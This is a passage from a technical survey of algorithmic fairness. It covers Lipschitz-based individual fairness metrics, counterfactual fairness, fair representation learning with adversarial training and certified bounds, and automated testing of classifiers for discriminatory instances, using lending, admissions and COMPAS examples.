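All of this depends on the metric, which Dwork and colleagues say is one of the hardest parts of their framework to justify. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They thought it would be, at best, society's current approximation to the truth. Olson, Deng and colleagues write in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) that individual fairness is not widely used because a metric is difficult to obtain.

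The choice of distance formula can alter the result of a test. In experiments reported in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), switching formulas made little difference to measured individual fairness in a simulated hiring task, but a larger one in fraud detection.

One approach is to learn the metric from human judgments. People find it hard to put a number on how different two applicants are, so Olson and colleagues use an easier question: is person i more similar to j or to k? They assume that the metric has the form

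d(x, y) = √( (x − y)ᵀ K (x − y) ),

where x and y are lists of the two people's characteristics and K is a table of weights. Learning the metric means estimating K. They also assume that experts make random mistakes, and more of them when the choice is close:

P(expert says j is closer) = e^d²(i,k) / ( e^d²(i,j) + e^d²(i,k) ).

If the squared distances to j and k are 1 and 2, the expert correctly picks j as closer 73% of the time. Olson and colleagues proved that their estimate approaches the true K as the numbers of people and computing steps grow. An earlier method by Ilvento needed error-free answers and some numerical distances.

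Such a proof assumes that there is one true metric and that the experts' mistakes are random. Fleisher objects that people share biases about race and sex, often without knowing it, so consulting more experts gives a more precise estimate of a biased metric. He proposes using group tests alongside a learned metric, since the tests may reveal a bias that all the experts share.

Without assumptions about its form, no sample of judgments can guarantee the full Lipschitz condition, because experts who have compared 1,000 pairs have said nothing about the other million. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, therefore settle for averages. They choose a large collection of sets of pairs, and require that in every set

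average |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ average d(x, x′) + τ,

where f is the model's prediction and τ is a small tolerance. The number of judgments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million roughly doubles it. Each set must, however, make up a reasonable share of the pairs that the experts sample.

The sets have to be narrow to protect anyone. If the only set compares one racial group with another, the average distance may be large, and a lender could favour unqualified members of the richer group over qualified members of the poorer one. In a narrow set of very similar people, with an average distance of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.03, predictions can differ by at most 0.05 on average, so at most a quarter of the pairs can differ by more than 0.20. This limit is useful to a regulator, but less useful to a refused applicant, who may belong to one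 of the pairs that differ by more than 0.20.

### Training a model to respect a metric

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) reports a trial of the whole process on COMPAS data. For each group of defendants, African-American and Caucasian, ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs from cards that omitted race, and they agreed moderately well. Then 30 Black and 30 white respondents judged whether particular gaps in risk score between similar defendants were acceptable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median acceptable gap was about 0.04 for the Black panel and 0.06 for the white panel, but the data did not establish a real difference between the populations the panels were drawn from.

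Shah trained models with a penalty for pairs whose scores differed too much. Tightening the permitted gaps from 0.10 to the panels' figures cut violations from 22.1% to 3.4%, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%, so enforcing a metric need not reduce accuracy much. The result does not show that the model treated defendants as the annotators would have wished, because the metric in this experiment used some different inputs from the one fitted to their answers.

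Shah also found that rescaling a model's scores can be enough to pass such a test. When he moved every score in the looser model nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that 0.9 became 0.54 and 0.2 became 0.47, violations fell to zero. No defendant's classification changed, because every score stayed on the same side of 0.5, and accuracy stayed at 68.1%. Only measures of the scores' quality got worse. Rescaling would not help a model pass the original condition of Dwork and colleagues if the court used that threshold, because their condition compares the odds of each decision, and scores of 0.49 and 0.51 would still lead to opposite decisions. Shah also points out that his condition compares people only within a community, so a model that gave everybody in one community a score of 0 and everybody in the other a score of 1 would pass.

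Yurochkin, Bower and Sun avoid the need for a full similarity metric by training a model to give the same result when a person's sensitive features change. This is close to tests that flip only the protected attribute. Fleisher objects that affirmative action can never count as fair under such a model.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with the same person in an imagined world where the protected attribute is different. Their definition is

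P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y ∣ X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y ∣ X = x, A = a).

Here A is the protected attribute, X is all other recorded data, and U represents unmeasured background traits. Changing A from a to a′ must leave the distribution of predictions unchanged. Working out what else would change along with A requires a structural causal model, which Carey and Wu (2022) describe in *The Fairness Field Guide* as a set of equations that determine each variable from other variables and outside factors.

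In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose the taste for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. For a member with X = 3, the calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background trait: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
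2. Change A from 1 to 0 and leave U alone.
3. Recompute the taste for red: X = 0 + 2 = 2.

A premium based on X is unfair because it would fall if the driver's race changed. A premium based on X − A would stay the same, but the insurer must know the driver's race to calculate it, so leaving race out would make the pricing unfair. However, if two drivers have the same taste for red, X = 3, the one outside the group has U = 3 and pays more than the one in the group. To anyone who sees only the cars, the insurer charges two identical customers different prices because of race.

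Kusner and colleagues applied the definition to a survey of 21,790 US law students to predict their first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex affect both college grades and entrance exam scores, so the definition ruled out using those grades or scores directly. One of their models used a hidden variable called "knowledge", and another used only the part of the grades and scores that race and sex don't explain. The typical prediction error was 0.929 for the first model and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex.

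Kusner and colleagues then tested whether the ordinary models were unfair. They assumed that their own "knowledge" model was true and used it to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. The ordinary models' predictions shifted with race but hardly with sex, because sex barely affected the scores in the fitted "knowledge" model. Someone who assumed different causal links could reach a different conclusion from the same records. Kusner and colleagues accept that the equations in such causal models are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

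*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes the usual defence of causal models, which is that they make explicit the assumptions that other tests leave unstated. This helps in a dispute because an opponent can attack a particular causal link, but it doesn't settle who is right. Kusner and colleagues suggest using predictive models that are approximately fair under several rival causal accounts, which would at least stop an operator from relying on the most convenient one.

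The definition is also in dispute. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies a different counterfactual criterion to the law-school data and finds that it can lead to a different choice of model. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity. The claim has some basis, because "knowledge" in the law-school model is independent of race, so predictions based on it alone are distributed identically in every racial group. But parity can also hold when a model harms half the members of a group because of their race and favours the other half, which counterfactual fairness forbids. Lay people seem to like counterfactual fairness, as participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) often chose it when they could pick their own measure.

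### Philosophical objections

Fleisher argues that similar treatment is at most a necessary condition of fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a risk tool whose makers raise everyone's score by the same amount for no reason. Someone who defines fairness as similar treatment could say that these cases are unjust, or merely bad, but not unfair. Fleisher replies that a rejected student who called the policy unfair would be using the word correctly. Even apart from that, Fleisher argues, a definition that permits such policies is of little use for making machine learning ethical.

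He also argues that the condition is circular as a definition. Imagine two universities whose admissions models take account of race. One model has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, who do better at that university partly because Black students face racism. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset unequal access to test preparation. Both can satisfy the condition, because a suitable metric exists for each. Someone has to decide which uses of race are fair before building a metric that tells them apart. Similarly, Binns notes in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that critics have long called "treat like cases alike" empty because it doesn't specify which cases are alike. The best reply, which Fleisher largely accepts, is that people can still record their moral judgments in a metric and then use the Lipschitz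 condition to find where a classifier departs from them.

That reply needs a coherent metric, and Fleisher doubts that one always exists. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then retakes the entrance exam and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose means that both candidates are equally far from the ideal student, Claire's distance from the ideal must be the same before and after the retake, even though her higher score clearly brought her closer. No metric can satisfy both conditions. The committee could respond that rough distances are good enough because a metric only has to limit how differently the committee treats people, but it would then have to defend those distances to the applicants who lose out.

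Binns mainly argues against the belief that individual and group fairness conflict in principle. Suppose a college concludes that disadvantage costs applicants from one group an average of 100 points on an entrance exam. It can act on that view by requiring demographic parity, or by using a similarity metric that treats a 1500 from that group like a 1600 from another. If it concludes instead that the gap reflects people's free choices, it can use unadjusted scores in its metric, or require equal calibration. The real conflict is between the two explanations of the gap. This seems right, and it means that a rejected applicant with a 1550 can't just point to someone with a lower score who got in. He has to challenge the 100-point adjustment. Colleges rarely have good evidence for such a figure, so that dispute may be just as hard to settle.

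Binns also separates individual fairness from individual justice, the idea that each case deserves to be judged on its own. A classifier gives the same odds to everyone with the same inputs, whatever else is true of them and whichever fairness metric it satisfies. Satisfying a metric therefore doesn't address an applicant's complaint that nobody looked at her case.

### When the operator chooses the metric

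A lender that writes its own metric can make sure its classifier passes the test. If it sets the distance between every two people at 1, no classifier can fail. It could do this less obviously by setting large distances between people in different postcodes. Fleisher regards a pass as "defeasible evidence" of fairness, meaning that other findings can outweigh it. When the lender wrote the metric, even that overstates what a pass shows, unless outsiders can inspect and criticise the metric.

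A failure under the lender's own metric is much stronger evidence than a failure under someone else's. The lender has said that two applicants are 0.1 apart but has given them approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so it can't object that the measure of similarity is someone else's. It could still answer, sometimes correctly, that the metric left out a relevant difference between them. But if it can revise the metric after every complaint, no pair will ever count against it, so a failure carries weight only if the lender set the metric before making the decisions.

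The applicant must also be able to show the failure. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that a finite amount of evidence should be enough to show any breach of individual fairness. Under the Lipschitz condition, two people are enough if their approval probabilities are known, but applicants see only decisions. If a lender lawfully gives two similar people approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and decides each case separately, it will approve the first and refuse the second 18% of the time. One such pair of decisions therefore doesn't prove a breach, so a challenger needs access to the model or a way to query it.

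Someone other than the lender can supply the metric. Dwork and colleagues note that an outsider can use the condition to detect unfairness even when the metric relies on data that the classifier never had. For example, a regulator could judge two applicants to be similar because both have always paid their rent, and ask why their chances of getting a loan differ so much. If the lender replies that it doesn't collect rent records, the regulator can ask why it doesn't collect them.

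## Fair representation learning: hiding group membership in the data

A regulator who uses any of these tests on a lender's classifier must repeat the test each time the lender retrains it, and do the same for every other lender. Fair representation learning is meant to do the work once, before anyone trains a classifier. It transforms the data into a fair representation, which keeps useful information about each person but hides the person's group. If the representations of groups A and B have exactly the same distribution, any classifier that uses only these representations must approve the same share of both groups, whoever trained it and for whatever purpose. Most methods are therefore designed for demographic parity, or equal selection rates, and allow some remaining gap.

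### Who answers for what

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) divides the work among three parties. In its lending example, the data producer is a credit bureau that transforms the records, the data user is a bank that trains a classifier on them, and the data regulator is a government authority that oversees the arrangement. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020), the regulator also chooses the definition of fairness. The producer gives the regulator a guarantee about fairness and tells the user how much the transformation may reduce accuracy.

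In this arrangement, the bureau is accountable for keeping the gap between groups within the limit, and the bank is accountable for how well its classifier predicts and how it uses the predictions. The bank never sees the original records, so the regulator doesn't have to trust the bank's motives. McNamara and colleagues point out that a bank interested only in accuracy, if it tested the data itself, would have a perverse incentive to use a weak learning algorithm, which would miss the group information and make the data look fair.

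Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, put all three roles inside one company. The leadership sets the fairness criterion, one team prepares the data, and other teams build models that don't each need a separate audit. This saves the company work, but an outsider has less reason to accept the result, because the company sets the standard and also reports whether it was met.

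### Prototypes

Zemel and colleagues introduced the approach in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). Their method describes each person by their resemblance to a few prototypes, which are artificial records that the training procedure places among the real ones. If v₁ to v_K are the prototypes and d is a distance, the weight of a person with record x on prototype k is

M_k(x) = e^−d(x, v_k) / (e^−d(x, v₁) + … + e^−d(x, v_K)).

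The weights add up to 1, and nearer prototypes get larger weights. If a person is at distances of 0.5 and 2 from two prototypes, their weights are 82% on the first and 18% on the second. This is a soft assignment, since nobody belongs wholly to one prototype.

Training then moves the prototypes to make a three-part loss as small as possible:

L = a × L_parity + b × L_reconstruction + c × L_accuracy.

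For the parity part, the procedure compares the two groups' average weights on each prototype and adds up the differences. For reconstruction, it rebuilds each record as a weighted average of the prototypes and measures how far the copy is from the original. For accuracy, it gives each prototype an estimated chance of repayment, predicts a person's chance as the weighted average of these, and compares the prediction with whether the person repaid. If the two prototypes above have repayment chances of 0.9 and 0.3, the person's predicted chance is 0.79. The producer chooses a, b and c, and so decides how much accuracy to give up for parity.

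When the parity loss is zero, both groups have the same average prediction, regardless of the prediction assigned to each prototype, but the weights can still reveal group membership. Suppose there are two prototypes and everyone in group A has a weight of 50% on each, while half of group B has nearly all its weight on the first and the other half has nearly all its weight on the second. The averages match, but anyone who sees the weights can tell the groups apart. The producer could prevent this by drawing one prototype at random for each person, using the weights as probabilities, and releasing only the draw.

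### Autoencoders and adversaries

Later methods replace the prototypes with a neural network, the encoder, that turns each record into a list of numbers z. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2016), Louizos and colleagues train it together with a second network, the decoder, that rebuilds the record from z and the person's group s. In the basic version, training maximises

E[log p(x ∣ z, s)] − KL(q(z ∣ x, s) ‖ p(z)).

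The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises information in z by measuring how far each person's z departs from a fixed noise distribution. The decoder receives the group separately, so encoding it in z does less to improve reconstruction. Because z can still contain some group information, Louizos and colleagues add a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy. This is the largest difference between the two groups' averages for any function of z in a chosen family. With a rich enough family, it is zero only if the groups' distributions of z are identical.

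Edwards and Storkey (2016) instead trained an adversary, a network that predicts the group from z. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, developed this approach with data users in mind. Their training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the encoder, decoder and classifier to predict outcomes and rebuild records well while making the adversary's predictions worse. The second holds those networks fixed and improves the adversary. After training, the producer keeps only the encoder. Madras and colleagues also score the adversary by averaging its errors within each group, because the usual score can misdirect its training when one group is much larger.

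They tested the method on the health records of more than 60,000 patients. They hid whether each patient was over 70, then trained ordinary classifiers for ten new tasks, such as predicting an insurance claim for a particular condition. The adversarial representation gave the fairest classifier of five methods on seven tasks. On average, its violation of equalized odds was about 20% smaller than that of a model trained on the raw data. But on one task, the gaps in false positive and false negative rates between the age groups added up to 44 percentage points, so a user who relied on the average would have been badly misled about that task.

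In *Deep Fair Learning*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use distance covariance instead of an adversary. This statistic is based on whether pairs of people who differ in the protected attribute also tend to be far apart in z, and it is zero only if z and the attribute are independent. The fairness gains largely remained when they discarded the original classifier and trained a new one on the same representation. Their guarantee covers only new classifiers from a specified family.

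### A limit on every classifier

For a guarantee that covers every user, the producer needs to know how different the two groups' representations are. Let P_A and P_B be probabilities in groups A and B. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any yes-or-no rule h based on z can produce:

TV = max over h of |P_A(h = 1) − P_B(h = 1)|.

A bank's classifier is one such rule, and its parity gap is the quantity inside the bars, so no classifier trained on z can have a parity gap larger than TV.

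Now let an adversary use h to guess the group, saying "A" when h = 1 and "B" when h = 0. Its balanced accuracy, BA, is the average of its success rates in the two groups:

BA = ½ × [P_A(h = 1) + P_B(h = 0)] = ½ × [1 + P_A(h = 1) − P_B(h = 1)].

Rearranging shows that the difference between the groups is 2 × BA − 1. The best possible adversary, with balanced accuracy BA*, makes that difference as large as it can be, and therefore

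parity gap ≤ TV = 2 × BA* − 1.

If the best adversary reaches 55%, no classifier can have a gap above 10 percentage points. At 50%, which is guessing, the gap must be zero. McNamara and colleagues prove that this limit is the tightest possible, because a hostile bank can reach it by approving exactly the people whom the best adversary classifies as group A.

The lender that used only postcodes did this by accident. Postcode is a representation with two values, and guessing "A" for North and "B" for South is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B. The balanced accuracy is 85%, so the limit is 70 points, which equals the gap in that lender's approval rates.

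Madras and colleagues prove a similar limit for equalized odds, using an adversary that also knows each person's outcome. The producer then needs the outcomes too. The parity version has the practical advantage that a credit bureau can compute it without seeing the bank's repayment records.

A small parity gap does not guarantee compliance with the four-fifths rule. A limit of 10 points allows approval rates of 50% and 40%, an impact ratio of 0.80, but also rates of 12% and 2%, a ratio of 0.17. McNamara and colleagues therefore derive a separate limit. If the groups are equal in size, and no value of z raises the probability of belonging to either group above η, the impact ratio cannot fall below (1 − η)/η. Guaranteeing a ratio of at least 0.8 requires η to be at most 55.6%. A rare value of z found almost only in group A would violate this requirement but barely affect the total variation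 distance. A bank that approved only people with that value would approve almost nobody from group B.

### When one adversary fails

The limit depends on the best possible adversary, but a producer can only train particular ones. If a trained adversary reaches 60%, the best one must reach at least 60%, which proves that group information remains. A trained adversary's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a different network, or the same network with more training, might succeed.

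Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how misleading an adversary's failure can be. They trained encoders on Twitter messages for simple tasks, such as predicting whether a message was positive or negative, with an adversary that guessed the writer's race, sex or age. Half the messages came from each group, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, so the encoder seemed to have hidden race completely. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and an attacker reached 59.7% on messages that had not been used in the adversarial training.

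The worst leak came from an encoder trained to predict whether a message mentioned another user. A new attacker identified race 63.1% of the time, although the adversary's success rate had been around 50% in training. By the formula above, a hostile user of that representation could create a gap of 26 points. Adversarial training still reduced the leak, because the attacker reached 71.5% without it. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once, but none removed all the information.

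Their networks were small by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the problem remains for data that is certified now and used later with better models. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns auditors and regulators that a downstream user may recover a protected attribute with a more powerful model than the one the producer used to hide it. An auditor should at least ask whether someone trained a new attacker after the encoder was final, and how strong that attacker was. A regulator learns very little from a producer that reports only the adversary from its own training run.

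### Bounding every adversary

One response is to limit what the representation can contain. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) does this by adding random noise to the representation. In its experiments, the noise was enough for a certificate calculated from samples to hold for several users who tried to recover the protected attribute.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, restrict the representation further, to a finite number of values. They want a certificate that holds with high probability for the actual data sample, makes no assumptions about the shape of the data or the user's model, and gives a useful figure on real data. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. The tree chooses its splits to minimise

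(1 − γ) × Gini_y + γ × (0.5 − Gini_s).

Gini measures how mixed a cell is, from 0 when all its members are alike to 0.5 when they are evenly split. The first part favours cells whose members have the same outcome y, the second favours cells with an even mix of groups s, and γ sets the balance between the two parts.

With a finite number of cells, the best adversary predicts, for each cell, the group whose members are more likely to fall in it. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling. If 60 of 100 sampled people in a cell belong to group A, the true share could plausibly be as high as 70%, but if 6,000 of 10,000 do, it is unlikely to exceed 61%. FARE takes the pessimistic end of such an interval in every cell, makes similar allowances for the sizes of the groups and cells, and adds up the results. The total is an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the parity gap of every possible classifier,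 provided the sample consists of independent draws from the population in question.

On the health records, a classifier trained on one FARE representation was 79.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 26.2 points, and the certificate was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had parity gaps below 39.1 points. FARE's best accuracy was at most 1.5 points below that of a model without fairness measures.

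Certificates can be much looser than this. For one new task on the same records, a representation had a measured gap of at most 20 points, but its certificate guaranteed only that the gap would not exceed 73. The bureau could truthfully call such data certified, even though a bank could approve 80% of one group and 7% of the other and still be within the certified limit. A regulator should therefore ask for the certified figure.

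*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that lets the producer set the largest tolerable gap and the confidence level in advance. FRG divides the data into two parts. It trains an encoder and then a separate adversary on the first part. It then measures the gap that the adversary produces on the second part and calculates an upper confidence limit for that gap. If the limit is above the tolerance, FRG reports that it found no solution. It doesn't try again with another encoder, because repeated attempts would eventually produce a pass by luck.

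Luo and colleagues set FRG's confidence level at 90% and trained it 20 times in each setting on three datasets, with tolerances as low as 4 points. FRG returned a representation at least 90% of the time, and the gap stayed within the tolerance at least 90% of the time. FARE also kept the gap within the tolerances, but the limits it certified were often several times larger than the gap the producer wanted to guarantee. Twenty runs are too few to test a 10% failure rate precisely, because a method that never failed in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%.

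FRG's guarantee also rests on stronger assumptions than FARE's. Both methods need independent draws from the population in question, but FRG also needs a sample large enough for its statistical test to work and access to the best possible adversary. In practice Luo and colleagues use a trained network instead, which leaves FRG with a milder form of the weakness that Elazar and Goldberg exposed. It is milder because the network is trained afresh against a frozen encoder, like the adversaries that found the leaks in 2018. Still, unlike FARE's certificate, FRG's might not hold against a better adversary developed later.

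### What hiding the group costs

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Even a perfect method would face this limit.

The proof is short. A group's error rate, the share of its members who get the wrong decision, must be at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. A lender that approves 50% of a group in which 60% would repay must be wrong about at least 10%. If both groups have the same selection rate r, then for the lender's groups

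error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |r − 0.6| + |r − 0.4| ≥ 0.2.

At least one group therefore has an error rate of 10% or more, even if the lender knows exactly who would repay. Approving 50% of each group would mean refusing 100 people in group A who would repay and lending to 50 people in group B who would default. The lender would make the fewest mistakes by approving 60% of both groups, which would mean 100 bad loans in group B and no mistakes in group A. The smaller group would then have an error rate of 20%, although the overall rate would be only 6.7%. If the lender allowed approval rates to differ, each percentage point of difference would lower the 0.2 minimum by 0.01.

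The theorem does not show that parity would make this lender less accurate than it is now. Its classifier misclassifies 20% of each group, so its error rates already add up to 0.4, twice the theorem's minimum. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) suggests aiming for accuracy parity, meaning equal overall error rates across groups, which doesn't rule out perfect prediction. The lender already meets this goal, but one group can still be wrongly refused more often than another when their overall error rates are equal.

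The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds carries over to representations. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that when base rates differ, a representation that hides the group both overall and within each outcome loses all its predictive value. Suppose that, among people with the same outcome, z has the same distribution in both groups. For any value of z,

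P_A(z) − P_B(z) = (0.6 − 0.4) × [P(z ∣ would repay) − P(z ∣ would not)].

If z also has the same distribution in the two groups overall, the left side is zero, so the bracket must be zero. This means z has the same distribution among people who would repay as among people who would not. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that partly hiding group membership can preserve some predictive value, and that larger differences in base rates worsen the trade-off.

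Separating the producer from the user can itself reduce accuracy. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) notes that the best classifier trained on a fair representation can never be more accurate than the best fair classifier trained on the original data. McNamara and colleagues call the loss from not trusting the user with the original data the "cost of mistrust", and found that it could range from zero to the maximum possible. In their experiments on census and ProPublica data, hiding group membership more strongly made predictions only slightly worse, apparently because plenty of useful information had little to do with sex or race. Stronger hiding also moved individual records further from the originals, which weakened the guarantee that similar people would get similar decisions.

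### New populations, new tasks and extra data

Zemel and colleagues hoped that anyone could use a fair representation "in a blackbox fashion" to make any classifier fair. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can do this for every population and task.

A representation that ensures demographic parity in one population may not ensure it when different people apply. Suppose a representation has two values, and each covers half of both groups in the national data, so the total variation distance between the groups is zero. At one branch, 60 of the 80 applicants from group A have the first value, but only 10 of the 40 from group B do. A classifier that approves only the first value approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B. Lechner and colleagues prove that any classifier that gives different people different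 decisions has an extreme parity gap in some population, by choosing one in which it approves everyone from one group and refuses everyone from the other.

They illustrate the problem with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, while the training data contain 10,000 and 20,000. This difference in proportions would do no harm by itself, because demographic parity compares rates within each group. But their proof relies on the applicants within each group being similar to those in the training data, so it fails if a different kind of person applies. A producer that knows the applicants' groups can recalculate the limit for each branch, but then it has to repeat the work every time instead of doing it once.

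The guarantee fails for equalized odds even if the population stays the same. Suppose a representation allows perfect prediction of both loan repayment and insurance claims. A hostile bank could lend to exactly the people who will make claims, and a guarantee for every user has to cover that bank. Lechner and colleagues prove that the guarantee can hold for both tasks only if the groups have equal base rates in each, or if the two tasks are equivalent. Perfect prediction is a strong assumption, and fairness may be easier to guarantee across related tasks. *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (Oneto, Donini and colleagues, 2019) proves that a representation learned from several similar tasks can carry both accuracy and demographic parity over to new ones.

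Many methods are barely designed for tasks other than the one used in training. Pouget and colleagues found that researchers mostly judge a representation only on that task. A representation that kept only a yes-or-no prediction for the task would score just as well. When Pouget and colleagues tested existing methods on eight new tasks, performance got worse as the tasks became less related to the original one. Some supposedly fair representations led to larger gaps between groups than a classifier trained with no fairness measures.

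A guarantee also fails if the user adds other data. Lechner and colleagues prove that two features can each be harmless alone but fully reveal group membership when combined. Suppose half of each group answers "yes" to each of two questions, but members of group A always give the same answer to both and members of group B always give different ones. One answer gives no information about a person's group, but both together always identify it. Banks already hold their customers' addresses and payment histories. The bureau's certificate covers a bank's classifier only if the bank leaves out all of this data, and a regulator would have to inspect the classifier's inputs to check.

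## Searching for pairs of people the classifier treats differently

A regulator who doubts a certificate for the data can test the finished classifier instead. The simplest way is to take an applicant's file, change only the protected attribute, and run the classifier on both versions. If the classifier rejects a woman's file but approves the same file with "male" in the sex field, the regulator has found a discriminatory instance, an input whose decision changes when only the protected attribute changes. Software engineers treat these inputs as bugs, and since 2017 they have written programs that generate thousands of files to find more.

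Most software tests need a list of correct answers, such as the right tax for each example given to a tax program. Nobody knows the right decision for an invented loan applicant, who will never repay or default. The attribute-flip test only requires that the right decision be the same for both versions of the file. Someone still has to judge whether it should be, and flipping a patient's sex should change the result of a model that predicts breast cancer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, that different definitions of fairness need different checks. They use "causal fairness" for the condition that flipping only the attribute never changes the result. Counterfactual fairness requires the result to stay the same when whatever the attribute affects is changed along with it.

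For a classifier f, other inputs x and two values a and a′ of the protected attribute, a file fails the test if

|f(x, a) − f(x, a′)| > γ,

where the tester chooses the tolerance γ. For yes-or-no decisions it is usually zero.

### Random sampling and local search

Themis, a tool that Galhotra, Brun and Meliou presented in 2017, generates random files and flips the attribute in each. It estimates the share p of all possible files that fail, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. After n files, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If about 3.5% of files fail, a margin of one percentage point requires roughly 1,300 files.

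Random sampling is a slow way to collect failures when they are rare. If 0.2% of files fail, the tester needs 500 tries on average to find one. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, reasoned that failures should come in clumps, since most classifiers give similar outputs for similar inputs. Their tool, Aequitas, first samples at random and then searches around each failure:

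1. Draw a file at random from all possible combinations of inputs.
2. Make a copy for every value of the protected attribute and run the classifier on each. If any two outputs differ by more than γ, save the file as a failure.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Take a saved file, pick one of its other inputs, such as hours worked, and raise or lower it by 1.
5. Test the changed file as in step 2. If it fails, save it, and raise the odds of picking the same input and direction again. If it passes, lower the odds of that direction.
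6. Go back to step 4 with the changed file. After a fixed number of rounds, move on to the next file saved in the random phase.

Udeshi and colleagues trained six classifiers on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and flipped gender. Their results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Classifier | All possible files that fail (estimate) | Files from the local search that fail | All possible files that fail after retraining (estimate) |
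|---|---|---|---|
| "Fair" support vector machine | 3.86% | 70.3% | 2.89% |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.33% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 35.0% | 6.68% |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 6.7% | 0.03% |
| Tree and forest combined | 7.73% | 37.9% | 6.06% |

The figures in the first row are easy to misuse. A complainant could truthfully report that 70% of the test files exposed discrimination, but this mostly reflects how good the search was at finding failures. Only about 4% of all possible files fail. The 4% isn't a rate among real applicants either, because it weights every combination of inputs equally, including combinations no applicant has. To measure the rate among real applicants, an auditor would flip the attribute in their files and count how many decisions change. If 30 of the lender's 1,500 decisions changed, the rate would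 be 2%.

The first classifier also failed more than ten times as often as the ordinary one of the same type, even though it was designed to be fair. So an operator who calls a model fair has to specify which test it passed.

### Solvers and gradients

Themis, Aequitas and symbolic generation can all test a classifier from outside, as long as the tester can submit files and see the results. Symbolic generation approximates the classifier around one file with a short list of conditions, such as "income above 30,000" and "no previous default". It then reverses one condition and passes the new list to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints. The solver produces a file from a part of the input space that the search hasn't yet covered.

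ADF and EIDIG require a neural network's internal weights, which an outsider can rarely get without the operator's cooperation. They use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. ADF first moves a pair of files that differ only in the protected attribute towards the boundary between the two decisions, until one file falls on each side. It then creates new pairs by slightly changing inputs that barely affect the score, so that the two files in each pair probably stay on opposite sides. EIDIG speeds this up by carrying over part of each step's direction into the next and by recalculating the gradient less often. Both methods can get stuck where the gradient is nearly zero. NeuronFair, a later tool, uses the activity of individual neurons to avoid this.

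Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, offer an add-on for such tools that estimates from the training data which other feature the protected attribute affects most. In one set of law-school records, for example, race was most strongly linked to the entrance exam score. The search then starts from pairs that may differ in both the protected attribute and that feature, and varies the remaining features. Finally, the add-on matches the invented files with real records that differ from them only in the protected attribute.

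Du and Chen made 1,296 comparisons across eight datasets, four models, six search tools and three measures, and their add-on improved the result in 93% of them. The gains were often a few percentage points. On census data with gender as the protected attribute, for example, the share of NeuronFair's 10,000 files that failed rose from 32.5% to 36.1% for one neural network. The estimated causal links don't have to be true to be useful here, because a wrong link only makes the search less efficient. In the graph for the census data, age affects gender by way of marital status, which is impossible. That error would be a serious problem for a party that relied on the same graph to argue about what gender causes.

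### When a search finds nothing

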